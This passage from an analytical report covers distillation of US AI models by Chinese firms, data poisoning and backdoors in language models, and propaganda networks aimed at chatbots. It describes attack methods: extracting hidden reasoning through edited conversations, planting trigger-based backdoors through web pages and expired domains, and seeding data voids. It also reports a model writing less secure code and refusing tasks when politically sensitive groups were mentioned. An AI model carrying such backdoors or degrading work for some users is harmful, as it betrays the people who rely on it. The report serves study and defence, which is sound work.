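The provider therefore has to look for groups of accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Prompts can also reveal a campaign. A single request for careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations that exercise the same narrow skill suggest that somebody is building a training set. Detecting these patterns requires comparing activity across many accounts, and preferably across several companies, because distillers spread their requests over different providers and resellers. This method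 cannot catch a company like SenseTime when the company only buys transcripts that someone else has saved.

### Commercial copying or state operation?

News coverage often presented the accusation as one against the Chinese state. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) wrote of "China-backed actors", but Kratsios accused entities based in China, and their location does not establish who backs them. The September advisory goes further than the memo, but alleges only that the Chinese government was aware of the activity. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* makes the same point, noting that the agencies were cautious about the government's role but specific about technique.

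On the scale that Healey proposed and Interface uses, an attack is state-backed only if the state at least encouraged it, so awareness is not enough. There is some evidence of encouragement in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, for which Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that Beijing promotes distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. But a government can promote distillation without promoting fake accounts, because researchers can distil from models whose weights are public, many of them Chinese, without breaking anyone's rules.

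The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes work by bodies linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, on distilling closed models without detection and hiding the origin of the copy. This shows that parts of the state want the capability, but it does not connect them to the campaigns of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Some of Anthropic's own findings are evidence against close state control. Moonshot forwarded to Claude a customer's surveillance footage of one person, taken by cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. The user who uploaded it probably had PLA ties. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a police case management system. It also forwarded another customer's working passwords for a Russian government database. An intelligence service running these operations would be very unlikely to send such material to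 an American company. The operations look much more like the work of businesses that wanted better models quickly and didn't tell their customers, including official ones, what they were doing.

An American official told Reuters that when US Commerce Department officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, and made no concrete commitments. On the public evidence, this is commercial copying that the Chinese government probably knows about and tolerates. Calling it state-backed would require evidence that officials encouraged unauthorised distillation, and nobody has published any.

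### How much ability transfers

Kratsios conceded in the April memo that foreign actors cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American systems and instead make similar models to sell for less, according to a paraphrase in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Reuters also concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but does not remove the need for advanced computing power.

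Controlled experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect, and one of the most useful comes from DeepSeek. In the paper that introduced R1 in January 2025, its researchers took a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and trained it on about 800,000 examples that they had prepared largely with R1, a model some twenty times larger. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size and family by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. They then tested both on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench):

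| Test | Trained without a teacher | Trained on R1's answers | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| Science | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| Programming | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Training on the teacher's text closed nearly four-fifths of the gap in mathematics, two-thirds in programming and just over two-fifths in science. The researchers used only the second objective, the one available to outsiders. However, they had R1's complete reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI try to withhold. All three tests also have answers that a program can check.

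A small set of examples can produce a large gain. In *s1*, a study led from Stanford, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions and collected reasoning and answers for them from one of Google's Gemini models. After training on these, another 32-billion-weight Qwen model solved 15 of the 30 problems in the same mathematics competition, up from 8. The examples probably taught the model to work at length and check itself, and so to use what it had learned in pre-training, since a thousand examples cannot teach a model much new mathematics. A model that had learned little mathematics in pre-training would have gained much less.

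*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. The student models of 2025 started from much better base models and learned from written-out reasoning, so this result no longer holds for mathematics or code. It is still a good reason not to judge a copy's ability by its style.

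Anthropic claims more than these studies can support. It says that distillation in its own research produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. This fits the published experiments, where 800,000 examples were enough. Anthropic also says that a distilled model can help users acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. The claim about dangerous capabilities is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. Anthropic gives no figures for any of these claims.

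This evidence does not show how much any particular Chinese model benefited from Claude's or GPT's answers. In the spring, Just Security judged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one developer. The agencies later placed it at the "core" of all six companies' strategy, but the public accounts of the advisory contain no measurement to support that claim. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which only its developer can do.

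The timing of releases offers a weaker clue. Uren quotes DeepSeek's statement, in its technical report on V4, that the model trails the leaders by about three to six months. A company that relied heavily on distillation would always trail, because it cannot collect answers from a model before its release. But a company that worked independently with fewer chips would also trail.

American developers tightened their defences during 2026, and in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 then missed its expected November release. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay to both measures, so their effects are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing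 could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows the updates between major releases. Those updates come from post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. Limits on computing power affect the pre-training of flagship models. This fits the experiments, in which the student always began as a capable model that had already been pre-trained.

### Whether it is theft

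None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, DeepSeek had earlier said that its V3 model used naturally occurring data from the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. That denial does not cover DeepSeek's later models, other American developers or any ChatGPT text that its web crawlers picked up by chance. Moonshot told Chinese media that the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation. OpenAI has since said that it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot.

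China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", and in September a spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. China has also promised countermeasures if the United States uses the allegations to "contain" it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

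The more substantial defence is that distillation is standard practice. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unauthorised collection. They also have interests in how distillation is treated. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, and in August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, which it openly said was trained using distillation.

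American developers' complaints about copying are also awkward because authors, artists and news organisations are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. Thinking Machines, an American developer, also used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. But Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

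The law gives AI companies little help against distillation. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines it in a clear, usable way, and that this is why the American companies lobbied their government instead of suing. Much of what the companies describe is wrongful on other grounds, though. Anthropic says that the proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Those practices can accurately be called theft, whereas breaking a provider's terms of use is a breach of contract. A company that only buys transcripts from a reseller may have no contract with the provider to break. Taking a model's answers leaves the owner with the model but without a competitive advantage, and legislators have yet to decide whether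 that counts as theft.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation before it acts, because banning them one at a time achieves little. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that look for signs of distillation in requests, and may ask a suspicious customer to prove their identity.

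Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning and has stopped new API accounts from editing certain earlier parts of a conversation, which some distillers did to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. These measures also affect honest customers. A developer who wants to know why an agent made a mistake can see only a summary of its reasoning, and one with a good reason to edit those parts of a conversation can no longer do so from a new account.

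Wrongly flagging honest customers is a bigger problem, because distilling accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has ten million honest accounts and 4,000 distilling accounts, and its detector catches 90 percent of the distilling accounts but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 3,600 distilling accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts will be honest. Combining several signals reduces that share, but universities that test models and companies that process large archives will still look more like distillers than most customers do.

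The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them, because a distiller who noticed the change would switch to another route. The agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but providers can do this only if they already know who those people are. Anyone else whom the detector flags by mistake will pay full price for worse answers and may build on the errors. Unlike customers who lose an account by mistake, they won't know that they have anything to appeal. Now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user who gets a poor answer has reason to wonder whether the provider made it worse on purpose.

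Providers could make fewer mistakes by sharing what they know about fraudulent accounts. American developers exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, has limited this. Congress is considering a bill that would create a confidential channel to the government, a public list of offenders and a power to impose sanctions on them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to theft. Uren doubts that any of this will stop Chinese developers, because they have too much to gain, and thinks that limits on chips would do more.

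Without such cooperation, a developer that improves its own defences may mainly shift the problem to its competitors. Zhipu first tried to collect Fable's answers on cyber security, but gave up after finding that Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which Anthropic says they chose because they judged the safeguards weaker.

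## Poisoning training data and planting backdoors

Poisoners add text to the data a developer will use to train a model, whereas distillers collect answers from a finished one. Even a few poisoned documents may be enough to change how the trained model behaves.

### How poisoned text changes a model

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to predict poisoned text just as it does for honest text. The effect of the poisoned text depends largely on how much other text counteracts it. This helps explain why attackers can expect very different results when they try to damage a model generally, plant a backdoor, or slant its output on one subject.

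To damage a model in general, an attacker has to compete with all the honest text in the collection, so the poisoned share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of corrupted text and measured how well they predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. C and a are fitted to the results. In the simplest theory, a is 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training. A saboteur would still need a lot of poison, and the developer would probably notice, because developers track how well a model predicts text throughout training.

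A backdoor needs much less poisoned data because its trigger can be a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean documents, so training on those documents does little to undo what the model learns about it.

Poisoned training data can slant what a model says about one subject, such as a company or a war. The slant has no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may see it. Honest text about the subject weakens the slant, so obscure subjects, which have less of it, should be easier to target. Slanting is one concern about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites.

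### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute published what they called the largest pre-training poisoning experiments to date, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because it was harmless and they could measure it without any further training.

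Each model was tested on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

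The same pattern appeared when the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German. It also appeared when they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a Llama model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack succeeded when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. The table compares the two assumptions for documents of about 1,680 tokens each, the same length as those in the study. The last row uses the estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, a size the study did not test.

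| Weights | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 520 billion | 11 trillion | 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, their work doesn't grow with each new generation of models, and larger datasets give them more places to plant those documents. But the number of documents may never have been the main obstacle. Anthropic argues that attackers struggle mostly to get their text into the training data at all, and that an attacker who could guarantee that a single page was included could just make the page longer.

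The study leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model. It also covers only simple behaviours, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write flawed code or bypass its safeguards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

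### Getting the poison in

The practical threat dates from 2023, when Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could poison a dataset by buying expired web domains it draws on. They also found that an attacker could sometimes predict when a dataset's makers would copy a page that anyone can edit, such as a Wikipedia article. A later survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, at about $60, so cost would not stop any intelligence service.

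A developer's own filters are more of an obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled. About 72 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed an open developer's filters. Multiplying these figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 percent chance of success.

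At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the collection. That is a lot for one person, but a government that already runs networks of automated accounts could easily do it. The attacker would still not know which attempts had worked. Text planted through advertisements never reached the training data, because crawlers did not capture it.

### What survives later training

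In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the step that Souly and colleagues had left out. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

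They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in that company's own requests without any further action by the attacker. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted how often at least one attempt produced the malicious command:

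| Weights | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than the risk from any single request, because an agent had 32 chances to fail. But a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

The results do not confirm that 250 documents would be enough for a backdoor of this kind. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. They trained models of every size on the same amount of data. The rise with model size therefore suggests that larger models retain a backdoor better, but the experiment did not test whether more clean data would dilute it.

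Poisoning meant to bias a model's preferences was less durable. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to statements favouring either one. The poisoned text shifted preferences in models of every size. After ordinary instruction training on clean data, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15 percent. If the retained share keeps falling as models grow, a state trying to influence a frontier model's answers will get little from poisoning its pre-training data, and may do better with pages that the model retrieves when it answers.

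### When the suspect is the developer's own government

A government with power over a developer can shape a model without sneaking text past the data filters. It can tell the developer what the model must say, or order it to plant a backdoor during the later training that outsiders cannot reach. Chinese law openly dictates what models say by requiring AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". It also requires developers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A slant that follows from a published law is censorship rather than a covert attack, but it also affects the model's foreign users.

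CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain topics that are politically sensitive in China. The company gave R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for. It tried 121 combinations, five times per task. Without such phrases, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or API, so the refusals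 came from the model itself.

The refusals are clear evidence of political training, but the evidence on code quality is weaker. Each combination produced only 250 answers, and among 121 combinations a few would stand out by chance, although chance would not make those more likely to involve topics that Beijing censors. Another AI model graded the code and agreed with a human grader on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would distort the comparison only if they were more common when the sensitive words were present.

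CrowdStrike says it cannot determine the cause and thinks deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly makes it behave badly elsewhere. A model that has learned to treat "Uyghurs" as something negative may unintentionally do worse work for them. The numbers fit this explanation better than a planted backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents hardly ever produced the malicious command without the trigger, while R1 wrote vulnerable code in a fifth of cases even without one. A saboteur would also gain little from a modest, unpredictable rise in flaws.

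The US government has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. Anyone can exploit this serious weakness, so it is not evidence of a backdoor. In December CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English, which suggests censorship for the home market more than propaganda for foreigners.

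CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, reported only on capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI plan calls for such evaluations. He opposes the administration politically and relies on press reports, but CAISI's May and July summaries are consistent with his complaint. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, also called American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". None of CAISI's summaries on DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 mentions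 a search for hidden triggers.

Companies often build on Chinese models, and doing so may remove a slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the evidence. But CrowdStrike found that a smaller model distilled from R1 often showed even stronger biases in the code it wrote. Honest answers to a few political questions therefore don't show that a distilled model's code is unaffected.

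### Finding a backdoor, and finding who planted it

No government or company appears to have publicly blamed a state for planting a backdoor in a model that people use. Researchers planted all the backdoors in the experiments above, in models they controlled. The lack of public accusations is weak evidence that states have not tried, because a backdoor affects a model's behavior only when someone supplies the trigger. Even a defender who found one might be able to trace it only to anonymous web pages.

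Ordinary testing will not find a backdoor. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. Testers have to search for the trigger, which is impractical unless they have some idea what it is. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and trying a million a second would take about 250 years. CrowdStrike could test for political words because it had a theory about which ones would matter.

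*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts the better methods by when defenders use them. Before training, they can remove suspicious documents. During training, they can limit the influence of examples that look unreliable. After training, they can examine the weights for signs of tampering or try to train the bad behaviour away. The methods used after training require access to the weights, so a customer who uses a model through an API has to trust the developer. A company that downloads an open model can check it for tampering, although nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. It is unclear how well any of these methods would work against a backdoor that an intelligence service had designed to evade them.

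Filters have to catch almost all poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter would have to catch 90 percent of 1,000 such documents, or 99 percent of 10,000, to get down to that number. Some developers have AI models rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of false claims intact. Anthropic thinks defenders have the advantage overall, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. That advantage is much smaller if the defender doesn't know what to look for.

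Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually try to run the attacker's command, so the user can confine it to an isolated machine, allow only approved commands or require a person to confirm risky ones. These precautions also work against backdoors that nobody has discovered. They do not help when a model gives slanted answers or writes subtly insecure code, because neither involves a forbidden action.

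## Publishing propaganda for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists can publish pages for chatbots to find when they look something up, even if their text never gets into a model's training data or its slant fades in later training. "LLM grooming" refers both to this and to getting propaganda into training data.

### Two routes into an answer

Planting propaganda in a model's training data is a slow form of data poisoning. Months may pass before the public uses a model trained on the planted pages, and by then nobody can tell which pages a particular claim came from.

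Retrieval is much faster. The chatbot turns the user's question into search queries, reads some of the results and writes an answer from them, so a new page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that many chatbots with web search answered factual questions about same-day news with 94 to 96 percent accuracy, a result no model could achieve from training alone. Most of their errors came from the search, which either missed the relevant pages or found a page on a related topic, leading the chatbot to correctly answer a different question from the one asked.

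Retrieval is also easier to measure, because most chatbots link to their sources and an auditor can count the links to propaganda sites. The count misses claims that a chatbot retrieves but doesn't cite. In the Global Disinformation Index's audit *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the analysts had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from.

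### Data voids

A data void is a question on which few reliable web pages exist. Researchers first described data voids in search engines, where they appear after a sudden news event or when somebody coins a new term. A search engine's user can see that the results are an odd mix of blogs and forums, whereas a chatbot turns the same pages into a confidently worded paragraph.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who invents a supplement called Ulvexa and urges parents on a forum to look it up. The only pages about Ulvexa are the seller's. The researchers found or created 56 such data voids, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their page turned up in 31 percent of the answers. The figure was 42 percent for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers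 had submitted to search engines by hand, and much lower for pages left for search engines to discover. Only about a quarter of the answers that drew on a planted page warned the user about it, and sceptical wording in the question made little difference.

A single page can therefore be enough. But the experiment assumed that somebody had already persuaded the user to ask about Ulvexa by name. A parent who just asks which supplements are safe for children will probably never see the page.

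### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is a group of pro-Kremlin news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed them in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites on shared infrastructure. The oldest date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for places in and around Ukraine. In June 2023 they launched five more for readers in Western countries, all called "pravda", the Russian word for truth.

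The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, none of them original. Software copied text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated it badly. One French article rendered the name of France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column".

By March 2025 the network was targeting 49 countries in dozens of languages, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. VIGINUM found that each Pravda site averaged 31,000 monthly visits in late 2023, and NewsGuard later reported that one English-language site had only 955 monthly visitors. The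 network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

The German site may have slowed down since. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but an average of only 100 a day in June 2026.

VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. In a follow-up report, VIGINUM (2024) suggested that TigerWeb might be working for a client the agency could not identify. VIGINUM's evidence that the network has a Russian operator is stronger than its evidence that the Russian government directs it. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025 for running the network, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital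 forensics team.

### Is the network meant for machines?

The American Sunlight Project argued in February 2025 that a network publishing 20,000 articles every two days, with almost no readers, was probably meant for AI models. NewsGuard agreed, and quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives. His remark shows that Russian officials had heard of the idea, but it doesn't show what TigerWeb was trying to do, because Dougan has his own separate network of fake news sites.

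The most direct evidence of intent concerns a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, which the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for its part in Kremlin disinformation campaigns. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents. One plan called for creating about 200,000 web pages for Germany and editing at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Another proposed an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia, less than two months before an election there. Bloomberg found three sites of this kind, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents show that a Kremlin contractor wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it built the 200,000 pages, and contractors have reason to overpromise to clients.

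The Pravda network's effect on chatbots is probably in part a by-product of other aims. Its operators had been running automated news sites for nearly ten years before ChatGPT came out. The French site ranked high on Google for unusual phrases in the news, which helps it reach human readers as well as chatbots. DFRLab emphasises another use, republishing Russian outlets that EU sanctions keep from European audiences. The sites could have been meant for people despite their low readership, and operators whose client pays for volume might not mind having few readers.

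Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) add in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. An operator looking for data voids would favor subjects they hadn't covered. This suggests that the network isn't targeting voids carefully, but indiscriminate copying on this scale will fill many of them anyway.

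The operators most likely built a cheap copying system to reach people, then found, or were told, that chatbots drew on it too. The system also reaches chatbots through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite the network. VIGINUM had spotted an early case from December 2023, when a user added two Pravda links to a French article on a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the article appeared.

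### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Less than seven weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found a rate of 5 percent. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) found links to Russian state-attributed sources in 18 percent of answers.

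Two audits from 2026 differ just as widely. Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims. GDI tested two models and found a rate of about 70 percent for each.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Result |
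|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages | 300 | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one propaganda group | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
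| GDI, October 2026 | Claims from known data voids | 256 | Repeating the claim, even while disputing it | 70–71% |

The last column can't be read as a trend, because the choice of subject alone can greatly change the result. Alyukov and colleagues included three broad claims that major news organisations had already debunked, and none of the answers about those claims linked to a Pravda site. All 34 answers with such links came from narrow questions, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. GDI asked only about subjects that mainstream media had not covered, such as the supposed Russian capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Its 70 percent figure describes what happens once a user is in a data void and does not measure how often users end up in one.

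The wording of the question also matters. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six accepted the false premise that the Ukrainian president had banned it. Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it, and no chatbot answered with a Pravda link, according to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their study. NewsGuard's debunking was online by then, which may also have helped by giving the chatbots an accurate source. In November, UTS (2025), a comment from the University of Technology Sydney, reported that ChatGPT and Copilot called the claim false and linked to fact-checkers.

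To see how much wording could matter, suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 1 percent of its answers to neutral questions and in 49 percent of its answers to leading ones. One auditor asks 275 neutral questions and 25 leading ones, while another asks 100 neutral and 200 leading:

275 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.49 = 15 of 300 answers, or 5 percent

100 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.49 = 99 of 300 answers, or 33 percent

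Both auditors have measured the same chatbot correctly. The second mix is close to NewsGuard's, which tested each claim with an innocent question, a leading question and a prompt like one from a person trying to produce misinformation. Real chatbots are probably less sensitive to wording than this invented one. In ISD's test, the share of answers with Russian state-attributed sources rose from 11 percent for neutral questions to 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for those that demanded material for a fixed opinion. Any mix of those questions would give a share between 11 and 24 percent, a much narrower range than 5 to 33 percent. ISD counted citations rather than false statements, but its figures suggest that wording explains only part of the gap.

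The counting rules explain some of the rest. NewsGuard counts a false claim as repeated even if the chatbot urges caution. In a 2024 audit that used the same rule, 152 of 570 answers stated the falsehood outright and 29 added a disclaimer, according to a page from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Leaving out the answers with disclaimers lowers the rate from 32 to 27 percent. The rule makes a much bigger difference to GDI's results. Claude and Mistral Large have about the same headline rate, but of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral Large in 48 percent. That comes to about 20 and 34 percent of all answers, a measure that matters more to a reader than the headline rate.

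The samples are also smaller than they look. Alyukov and colleagues gave each of the four chatbots the same 13 prompts eight times, and three of them hardly varied their answers. Each prompt therefore accounts for nearly 8 percent of the result, so a few different prompts could have changed it considerably. Repetition was more useful for GDI, because Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

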